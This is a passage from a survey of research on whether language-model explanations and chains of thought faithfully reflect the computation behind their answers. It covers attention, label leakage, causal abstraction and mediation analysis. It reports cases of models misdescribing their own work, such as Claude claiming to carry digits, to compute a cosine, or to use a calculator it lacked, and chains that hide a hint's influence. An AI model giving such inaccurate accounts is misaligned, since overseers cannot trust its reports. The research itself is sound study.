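The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their second models call for caution from anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights. Jain and Wallace conceded that several explanations of a decision might be plausible and that the model might rarely produce their altered weights. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights of trained classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which is compatible with both papers.

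Some researchers then tried to make attention more faithful, while others, according to *Order in the Court* (2021), asked why anyone needed attention for this purpose when direct measures of importance already existed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why language models use words they have been told to avoid, still treats attention with caution, describing it as a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate which information the model uses. The share of attention on the forbidden word was almost the same when the model disobeyed (0.011) as when it obeyed (0.012).

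### Free-text rationales and label leakage

A free-text rationale isn't part of the input, so researchers can't test it by erasing it. Early papers instead scored such rationales by their overlap with human-written ones, which measures plausibility at best. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that if the correct label is A and the model predicts B, a rationale that argues for A will get the higher score, even though it can't be the model's reason for predicting B.

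Before large language models, researchers tested rationales by simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict the model's output after reading the explanation. The basic measure is the observer's accuracy with the input and the explanation, minus the accuracy with the input alone. However, an explanation can give away the answer, a problem called label leakage. For example, one question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". An observer can pick "exhaustion" without learning anything about how the model works. Label leakage is common in human explanations too, occurring in about 85% of those for commonsense questions and about 97% of those for a task on whether one sentence follows from another.

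Hase and colleagues didn't want to penalize leakage itself, since good explanations often leak. They wanted to prevent it from dominating the score. Their observer was another T5 model, trained to predict the first model's outputs. An explanation counted as leaking if the observer could predict the output from the explanation alone. They then calculated the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two groups equal weight:

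LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. The observer predicts 72 of those 90 outputs from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. The other 10 explanations mislead the observer, and its correct predictions drop from 7 to 5, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain is 16 points, but the LAS score is zero.

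The adjustment made a large difference. On the commonsense questions, the observer predicted one model's answers 92% of the time when given that model's explanations, slightly better than the 90% for human explanations. But the model's explanations had a LAS score of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with LAS scores, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label. Three of the researchers also took the observer's role on 600 examples, and their results agreed only moderately with T5's (a correlation of 0.29 for the gain on individual examples).

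A high LAS score still doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's reasoning. Models that wrote explanations to fit a given answer scored higher than comparable models that wrote them from the question alone. One of the higher-scoring designs predicted its answer first and then explained it, which makes post-hoc rationalization likely. Such an explanation can help an observer predict the output even if it played no part in producing that output.

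Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether a model's label and rationale are connected inside the model. One way to guarantee a connection is a pipeline, in which one model writes the rationale and a second chooses the label after reading only that. This assumes the rationale contains enough information to choose the label, but free-text rationales often don't. For example, the rationale "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" makes sense only to someone who knows the question, which asked what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. Letting the second model see the question as well raised its accuracy by 6 to 12 points on commonsense questions, even with human-written rationales.

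They therefore studied models that produce a label and a rationale together, and devised two tests:

- **Robustness equivalence.** They added random noise to the numbers representing the input words. If the label and the rationale depend on shared processing, they should break down at about the same level of noise. They did. In the hamburger example, both survived moderate noise, and at the next level the model lost the answer and explained that "a hamburger is a hamburger".
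- **Feature importance agreement.** They found the input words that mattered most to the label, removed them, retrained the model and checked whether the rationales got worse than after random deletions. They also did the reverse, removing the words that mattered to the rationale and checking the label. The two outputs relied on overlapping words in both directions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues presented these tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness. The noise test seems especially easy to pass, since enough noise will ruin anything a model writes. A test is useful only if unfaithful rationales tend to fail it, a property later work calls diagnosticity. Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured a rationale's quality by how well it predicted the correct label rather than the model's own label, because the model's outputs under noise were often too garbled to predict. This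 goes against Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep gold labels out of faithfulness tests.

### What tests of chains of thought inherited

The newer tests mostly keep the older logic and change what researchers intervene on.

| Earlier idea | Version for chains of thought |
|---|---|
| Erase the rationale and see whether the prediction changes | Delete or corrupt written steps and see whether the answer changes |
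| Insert a word that changes the prediction and see whether the explanation mentions it | Hint test |
| See whether an explanation helps an observer predict the output | See whether a chain helps an observer predict answers to altered questions |
| Compare the input words behind the label with those behind the rationale | Compare the written steps with the model's internal computation |

The insertion test came slightly later than the others. Sun traces it to 2023 work by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues on free-text explanations. Sun also describes a test that applies erasure to the model's weights. Deleting a step from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it, so researchers make the model unlearn that knowledge and check whether the answer changes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to free-text explanations of answers about images,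 by removing or keeping the parts of the input that mattered to the explanation.

The objections to earlier rationale tests also apply to tests of written reasoning. When He and colleagues erased entire chains, accuracy collapsed. This was close to a comprehensiveness test, but an empty chain may be as unfamiliar an input for a model that has always written one as a review with missing words is for a classifier, so the drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Deleting one step at a time also runs into redundancy, because a model can often reconstruct the missing step from its neighbours.

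Label leakage is more severe for chains of thought than for short rationales because a chain usually ends by stating the answer, so an observer asked to predict that answer can simply read it. In work on counterfactual simulatability, beginning with *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the observer instead predicts the model's answers to different but related questions, where copying the stated answer helps much less.

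## Whether a network has one true reasoning process

The usual definition of faithfulness assumes that a model has a reasoning process for the text to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 gives some reason to doubt this. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the network uses parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, another determines its exact last digit, and the network combines the two results. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. This method doesn't involve carrying the one, although the model said it did that when asked for its method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do sums internally without any such guide.

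The model's description is only partly wrong, because the network does find the last digit of 6 + 9, which is also the first step of the school method. It is less clear what the right description would be. The network works on the estimate and the last digit at the same time, but prose has to put one before the other, and neither order is more accurate.

Even the two-path description is only approximate. It comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that these graphs trace a "replacement model", in which more readable components imitate parts of the original model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that two mechanisms can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a graph might show steps that the original model never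 takes. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

The general argument against the usual definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A text is faithful only if it matches the process that produced the answer.
2. A process, in this sense, is a series of steps that someone could state as reasons.
3. A network's computation fits several such series equally well.
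4. So there is no single process for the text to match.

The first premise restates the definition. The second is necessary because there is a single process at the lowest level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone with access to a network can record every calculation it performs on an input. The record amounts to a proof that this input leads to this output, but it contains so many multiplications and additions that nobody could read it as a list of reasons. The paper uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. A chain of thought reads like a description of the algorithm. The dispute is therefore mostly about the third premise, and whether the facts about a network determine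 which algorithm it follows.

### How researchers match a network to an algorithm

The main theory for answering this question is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that changes to one have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as:

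τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is a change to the network. The function ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. Running the changed network and translating the result must give the same state as running the algorithm with the translated change.

The main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results.

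To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers can use an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the correct answer for both AABC and DEFF is "no", because one pair matches and the other doesn't. If researchers run the algorithm on AABC but replace its result for the first pair with the result from DEFF, it treats both pairs as mismatched and answers "yes". A network that uses the algorithm should also answer "yes" when researchers copy the corresponding activations from its run on DEFF into its run on AABC, even though it answered "no" to both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

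The hard part is knowing which activations correspond to "the result for the first pair". In a network that had learned this task, researchers could find no group of neurons that corresponded to it. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of many neurons. A rotation is a linear mapping, and most research of this kind allows only linear mappings.

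Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld regard this as much better evidence than an attribution graph alone, because the original model produced the new answer. They add that the features still came from the replacement model, so the intervention reduces their worry but doesn't remove it.

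### Evidence that several algorithms fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that the researchers could check an enormous number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. Someone could give either method as the reason for an output.

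The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when run alone. They found 85 that did this perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then chose two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for them. Both fitted perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

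None of the networks had exactly one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000.

The problem for written reasoning is smaller than these totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a chain of thought doesn't describe neurons. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself also might not be the one the full network uses. But neither objection is a reason to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms passed the interchange test.

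The networks were also very simple. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model has to perform far more than four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might not have the problem, but they want someone to show why it would disappear. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

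Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result. If researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, under four conditions. The network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. Every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text.

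Roughly, the result holds because the activations still contain all the information about the input, so a complicated enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm would have computed by that point, and label the activations with the result. After an intervention, it can select activations that make the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm predicts.

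Experiments showed that a computer can learn such mappings. On the task with two pairs, a flexible mapping reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in an untrained network with random weights. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which identifies the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm to untrained language models with 100% accuracy. The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

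### Restricting the mappings

An obvious reply is to ban mappings that perform the computation themselves. Philosophers had a similar debate about computers much earlier. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any program, because someone can always pair its successive states with the program's. David Chalmers and others answered that the object must also have the right causal structure. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even when the mapping must preserve causal structure.

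The theorem would not apply if only linear mappings were allowed. That restriction has some justification, because later layers can easily use information that a network stores in linear form. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case where a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks sometimes do. In the experiments with names, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's skill at the task, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues thought this favoured the linear mappings but couldn't justify that formally. Linear mappings sometimes even scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may have been performing part of the task themselves.

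Geiger and colleagues instead define implementing an algorithm relative to a class of allowed mappings, and they are willing to accept a very permissive class. On their view, a network may implement a bizarre algorithm, but that does not make the algorithm a good explanation of what the network does, because a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down, provided they can tell the arrows apart.

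The flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues fail a test of this kind. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the training sentences. This is good evidence that the mappings had memorized facts about particular names rather than found a step that the model uses.

Generalization doesn't settle every case. Suppose a network checks whether the first pair matches, and separately works out the final answer from all four objects, without comparing the second pair. Anyone who knows both results can deduce whether the second pair matches, so under a fairly simple mapping, the network does make that comparison. But to change only "the result for the second pair", a researcher would have to rewire part of the network instead of setting a value. Many people would say this network doesn't follow the obvious algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition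 is about which explanations are good, which depends on what people want to predict.

### Whether one explanation is privileged

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalizes well contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which they call its ur-explanation. An outside explanation has *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, so the intermediate values it predicts must be close to the network's actual activations at each layer. They contrast this with *behavioural faithfulness*, which requires only the same outputs as the network.

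Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. Scientific theories make accurate predictions about new phenomena, which would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Neural networks also predict new cases well, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the same argument to a researcher's explanation of a network. If the explanation predicts the activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, its success would be a strange coincidence if it were unrelated to the ur-explanation.

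This is a reasonable argument that networks contain structure for researchers to find, but a much weaker argument that only one explanation of it is correct, because two different explanations could both be successful. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Requiring a match at every layer would exclude many rival explanations, but someone has to decide which features of the activations matter and how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision people need and what they want to use the explanation for.

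Their ur-explanation also covers only a single pass through the network. They treat reading a chain of thought as a way to explain the larger system that runs the network repeatedly, so even a unique ur-explanation for each pass would not directly provide a standard for judging the chain.

Another reply is that several accounts can be true because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A program that trains a network with the Adam algorithm is also performing stochastic gradient descent, because Adam is a version of it. In the professor example, "the model deferred to an authority" and "the professor's line drew attention to a chemistry fact that favoured C" could both be true. Many explanations that seem to conflict may differ only in their level of detail. But Méloux and colleagues compared explanations at a fixed level of detail, and their two algorithms for XOR have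 conflicting intermediate steps.

### Stating the interventions

It is also possible to give up on finding the one true process and define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions. An account is then faithful if it correctly predicts what each of those interventions does to the answer. Suppose the professor's line is in the prompt, the model answers C, and three people give different accounts of why:

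| Account | Answer without the professor's line | Answer with the line kept but the written argument replaced by one for B |
|---|---|---|
| The written argument decided the answer, and the professor had no influence | C | B |
| The professor influenced the answer through the written argument | B | B |
| The professor influenced the answer directly | B | C |

The model answers B without the line, so the first account is false. The other two are equally faithful until someone also replaces the argument. If the model then answers C, only the third account fits both results.

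This approach has a large advantage for written reasoning because researchers can edit a prompt or a chain of thought without mapping activations to what they represent. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is therefore irrelevant to such tests. The mapping problem returns only for claims about the network's internals.

The drawback is that a result covers only the interventions on the list. Two accounts may agree on all of them but differ on one that isn't listed, and a researcher can make an account look good by choosing easy interventions. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic view, on which having several explanations doesn't matter as long as each one lets people predict and control the model. They suggest that researchers who take this view should state what the explanation is for.

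### Written tokens as definite steps

The evidence for underdetermination comes from computation inside a network, whose steps researchers have to infer. The tokens in a chain of thought, by contrast, form a definite sequence that anyone with access to the raw text can see. Even if each pass through the network can be described in many ways, it produces a particular token, which later passes take as input.

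Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 writes "6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95". If changing the carried 1 to a 2 makes the model write 10 for the tens column and 105 for the answer, then it is using the school method, at least at the level of the written steps. It may still find 6 + 9 by some odd combination of parallel paths, but the written steps don't describe how it gets 15. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so no such edit could have changed its sum.

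This reply has two limits. First, later passes can also read unwritten intermediate results from earlier positions, so the visible sequence may not be the only one that matters. Second, the role of the tokens may not be as definite as the tokens themselves, because a model could use a written sentence for something other than its English meaning, just as the models in the New York University experiment used meaningless dots. Editing the text can show that a sentence matters, but showing that its ordinary meaning matters takes more careful edits.

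### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg used a different argument, the pigeonhole principle, to predict that every method of explanation would eventually fail. There are fewer possible explanations than possible reasoning processes, so some processes must share an explanation. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and asked only that a method be faithful enough to be useful.

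The argument is strongest against an explanation meant to reproduce a model's reasoning on every input, such as a short list of rules that stands in for the whole network. It is weaker against a chain of thought about a single answer, because an explanation can leave out information and still be true. For example, "The professor's line changed the answer" is true of many different computations even though it doesn't describe how they differ, but it may leave out something a reader needs.

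There are still good reasons to measure faithfulness in degrees. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that behaves like a simple algorithm except on one input, where it makes a mistake. The only perfectly accurate account is a more complicated algorithm with the mistake built in. The simple one may be more useful, and it lets people describe the exception as an error.

But scoring faithfulness by degree doesn't settle which process the text should be compared with. The same text might closely match one account of the network and barely match another. Researchers can set a standard by specifying a set of interventions and scoring each account by the share of results it predicts correctly, as interchange intervention accuracy does. An account that correctly predicts 45 of 50 results scores 90%. That average can hide a pattern in the failures, since all five might be cases where an authority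 recommended an answer. Measuring faithfulness separately for different kinds of input, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, would help reveal such a pattern.

### Accounts that remain false

The underdetermination argument seems to succeed against anyone who calls a text *the* model's reasoning without saying at what level of detail, or under which interventions, the two should match. But it doesn't show that all accounts are equally good. The carrying method taught in school is a correct algorithm for addition, so if Claude 3.5 Haiku meets the theorem's conditions, there is some mapping under which it carried the one. Hardly anyone would think this makes the model's explanation right. The existence of such a mapping is a better reason to reject unrestricted mappings than to stop calling the explanation wrong.

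Researchers can also rule out some accounts of a network's internals without finding a single correct one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The attribution graph showed a route from the prompt to that symptom through a diagnosis. When researchers suppressed the features for that diagnosis, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits its second-choice diagnosis, a biliary disorder. There may be many good ways to describe this route, but an account in which the model goes straight from the prompt to the symptom, with no diagnosis, would not predict the change.

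Some accounts can be shown to be false with even less evidence. Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily compute. Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Their method misses much of what happens in the network, so this alone would be weak evidence that the account was false. But in one such case Claude wrote that it had used a calculator when it did not have one.

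## Causal faithfulness, or whether the answer depends on the written steps

A chain of thought is causally faithful if changing the written steps would change the answer. In the professor example, causal faithfulness depends on how much of the professor's influence reached the answer through the written argument for C and how much came directly from the prompt.

Statisticians ask the same kind of question about medicines and school programmes. They use the term "mediator" for a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Here the cause is the professor's line, the outcome is the answer, and the mediator is the chain of thought.

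### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that work even when causes combine in complicated ways. Let *p* be the original prompt and *c* the chain the model writes for it. Let *p*ₕ be the prompt with the hint (the professor's line) and *c*ₕ the chain the model writes for that prompt. Q(*p*, *c*) is the probability that the model chooses the hinted answer, C, after reading that prompt and that chain. Then, averaged over many questions:

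total effect = Q(*p*ₕ, *c*ₕ) − Q(*p*, *c*)

natural direct effect = Q(*p*ₕ, *c*) − Q(*p*, *c*)

natural indirect effect = Q(*p*, *c*ₕ) − Q(*p*, *c*)

To measure these, an experimenter has the model write both chains, pairs each prompt with each chain, and records the probability of C in all four cases. Suppose these are the results:

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under the hint |
|---|---|---|
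| Original prompt | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Hinted prompt | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The direct effect of adding the hint while keeping the model's original reasoning is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. The indirect effect of using the new reasoning without the hint is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. On these numbers, much of the professor's influence passes through the chain, whether or not the chain mentions the professor.

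For a natural direct effect, the experimenter holds the chain at what the model would have written anyway, while for a controlled direct effect, the experimenter chooses the chain. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would not take aspirin without treatment, but it has a controlled direct effect if a doctor supplies the aspirin. Similarly, a professor's opinion might not affect the answer when the original chain firmly supports B, but might determine it when an experimenter substitutes a chain that reaches no conclusion.

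Natural effects are hard to measure in people because they depend on a mixed condition, in which the exposure takes one value and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the other exposure. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) point out in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* that nobody can observe this condition. With a language model, an experimenter can create it by pasting the reasoning chain from one prompt after the other prompt.

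### Why the two effects need not add up

The direct and indirect effects sum to 0.70, which leaves 0.10 of the total. This remainder is an interaction. Adding the hint raises the probability of C by 0.25 when the model reads its original reasoning, but by 0.35 when it reads the reasoning written under the hint. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for this term, which in the notation used here is:

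interaction = Q(*p*ₕ, *c*ₕ) − Q(*p*, *c*ₕ) − Q(*p*ₕ, *c*) + Q(*p*, *c*) = 0.90 − 0.55 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.10

Because the two routes interact, the share of the effect that passes through the chain depends on whether the prompt or the chain is changed first. If the experimenter changes the prompt first, the direct part is 0.25 and the indirect part is 0.55, or 69% of the total. If the chain changes first, the direct part is 0.35 and the indirect part is 0.45, or 56%. Nguyen and colleagues don't see this as a flaw in the definitions, because they think asking for a single split arbitrarily assumes that the routes don't interact. To test whether there is any mediated effect, they recommend counting the direct effect first. By the same reasoning, someone who takes the chain's influence for granted and is looking for a bypass should count the indirect effect first, which here gives a bypass of 0.35.

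An interaction can account for the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

This could easily happen with a very candid chain of thought. Suppose the model writes only "I'll go with the professor's answer". When this sentence is pasted after the original prompt, which mentions no professor, it gives no reason to choose C, so the indirect effect may be about zero. The direct effect may also be about zero if the original chain contains a strong argument for B. An experimenter who reported only the indirect effect would conclude that this candid chain had no influence on the answer. Reporting all four probabilities is safer.

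### Early measurements

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, were early to treat the chain of thought as a mediator. They changed the question instead of adding a hint. For example, "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" became "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and the model got one question with the reasoning for the other. They measured effects by the loss of accuracy, in percentage points:

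| Task | Model | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (StrategyQA) | ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | ChatGPT | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 relied on its chain consistently. On the maths problems, ChatGPT's accuracy depended almost entirely on the chain, while for GPT-4 the question mattered more. For models with under 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues used chains written by GPT-4, because the smaller models wrote poor ones. They called the result a controlled indirect effect, a term with no counterpart in Pearl's scheme, since fixing the mediator can't block the direct path. These numbers measure whether a small model follows good reasoning supplied to it, not whether it follows its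 own.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, sorted models by which of the two routes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. To test the chain, they corrupted it, for instance by replacing its numbers with random digits, and on some tasks they also supplied a correct one. To test the prompt, they held the chain fixed and reworded the instructions or added a line such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. They did this for four models on six maths and logic tasks:

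| Structure | Prompt affects answer directly | Chain affects answer | Cases out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | No | Yes | 4 |
| Common cause | Yes | No | 5 |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Isolation | No | No | 5 |

Bao and colleagues regard the causal chain as the ideal. In the common-cause pattern, they think the model has already reached an answer and the chain of thought only explains it. GPT-3.5 showed both patterns. On GSM8K, corrupting the chain of thought cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%, while a wrong suggestion in the prompt made no difference. On the addition of long numbers, corrupting the chain of thought lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while a wrong suggestion lowered it from 78% to 23%. Over 60% of the model's incorrect chains of thought also led to correct answers.

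The four labels are cruder than the measurements behind them. In one test of the prompt's influence, a drop of 1.7 points on a task with 600 questions counted as an effect, but a drop of 2.5 points on a task with 204 questions didn't. Bao and colleagues accept that every model mixes reasoning with explaining to some extent. The follow-up paper, *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025), also gave GPT-4 a different label on two of the six tasks, including GSM8K, though the tests weren't identical.

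Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards moved models towards the causal chain, while training a model to copy another's reasoning did not. DeepSeek's R1 had the ideal structure on five of six tasks. R1 writes out its reasoning twice, first in a long thinking block and then as a worked solution in its reply. Replacing the thinking block with randomized reasoning never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 points, but corrupting the worked solution lowered addition accuracy from 99.6% to 27.8%.

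Fu and colleagues changed R1's thinking while holding the worked solution fixed. This blocked the most obvious route by which the thinking could affect the answer, which is through the worked solution, so they measured only the thinking's direct effect. That effect could be close to zero even if R1 had worked out the whole solution in its thinking, so their result doesn't show that the thinking plays no part in producing the answer.

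### Reasoning that never mentions the hint

When a hint changes the answer but the chain doesn't mention the hint, many researchers conclude that the chain is a post-hoc rationalization. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis to check whether such chains had any effect on the answer. They tested two small Llama models and a small Gemma model on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and calculated the natural effects on the probability of the hinted answer, as in the running example.

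With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for every model on every set of questions. Part of the professor's influence still passed through reasoning that never mentioned the professor. For Gemma, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect on two of the three sets, while for the larger Llama model, the reverse was true on two.

The effects also depended on the type of hint. The direct effect was generally larger when the researchers put the answer in metadata in the prompt. The indirect effect was generally larger when they used black squares to mark the right options in some worked examples and also the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that metadata reveals the answer outright, so the model relies little on its reasoning, while the squares are subtle enough to affect the answer through the reasoning.

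This is good evidence that a chain can affect the answer even when it leaves out the hint. It is weaker evidence that the argument in the chain affected the answer. Some of these chains state an answer, so a model could copy "the answer is C" from the end and ignore the rest, which would also count as an indirect effect. The models were small and not specialized for reasoning, so the effect sizes may differ in current models.

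### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Mediation analysis requires a specific change to the prompt, and someone has to think of it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* instead proposes three conditions that researchers can check on any prompt *p*, chain *c* and answer *a*:

- Sufficiency means that the chain leaves little doubt about the answer. Formally, H(*a* | *c*) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one answer is possible.
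- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer for someone who already has the chain. Formally, I(*p*; *a* | *c*) ≈ 0, where I is the extra information.
- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the chain, so a change to the chain can change the answer.

This sense of completeness is narrower than the usual one. A chain that ends "so the answer is C" can meet the condition without mentioning the professor, because a reader can predict the model's answer from the chain alone.

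To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the chain to a separate model and calculate the entropy of that model's answers. For the other two conditions, they block the model's attention while it answers, so that it can't look directly at either the prompt or the chain. They then compare its answer probabilities with the normal ones using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

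failure of completeness = KL( Pr(*a* | *p*, *c*) ‖ Pr(*a* | *c*) )

necessity = KL( Pr(*a* | *p*, *c*) ‖ Pr(*a* | *p*) )

Suppose the model normally gives C a probability of 0.90, and this falls to 0.60 without access to the prompt. Counting only C and "not C", the first divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23.

The third kind of measure uses gradients. For each token *t*, the researchers calculate *g*ₜ, the sensitivity of the model's loss on the answer to a tiny change in that token's numerical representation. The prompt's share of the total sensitivity measures the bypass, and the chain's share measures necessity. If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the prompt, 6 for the chain and 2 for the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.2 and the chain's is 0.6. The researchers rely mainly on these measures, partly because the KL measure of necessity ranked two models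 in the wrong order in a validation test. However, gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a step is a large change. Also, since the shares are sums over tokens, a long chain may get a high share partly because it is long.

The three conditions can come apart in several ways:

- A model that has memorized 5! may write out a correct multiplication. The chain is sufficient, since anyone can read 120 off it, but it isn't necessary.
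- If a model picks its answer at random after a vague chain, the prompt adds no information, so the chain is complete. It isn't sufficient, because nobody can tell from it what the answer will be.
- A chain may conclude "so it must be the option that mentions nitrogen". The model may need this to answer, but without the prompt neither it nor anyone else can tell which letter that is. The chain is necessary but neither sufficient nor complete.
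- In the running example, the reasoning matters a lot, yet the hint also has a direct effect. The chain is necessary but not complete.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* calls the conditions logically independent, which is slightly too strong. The information that the prompt adds can't exceed the uncertainty that the chain leaves, so I(*p*; *a* | *c*) ≤ H(*a* | *c*). A chain that leaves no doubt about the model's answer is therefore also complete. In practice, a chain can still measure as sufficient but not complete, because a separate model judges sufficiency. That model may assign all its probability to B after reading the chain, while the original model answers C because of the prompt.

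*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as completeness alone. It calls a chain faithful only if Pr(*a* | *p*, *c*) = Pr(*a* | *c*), so that the prompt affects the answer only through the chain. The nitrogen example suggests that this is too strict, because a model may need to look back at the question to understand its own notes, which hardly seems unfaithful. Wang and colleagues themselves note that the prompt helps a model interpret its chain.

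### Editing the text

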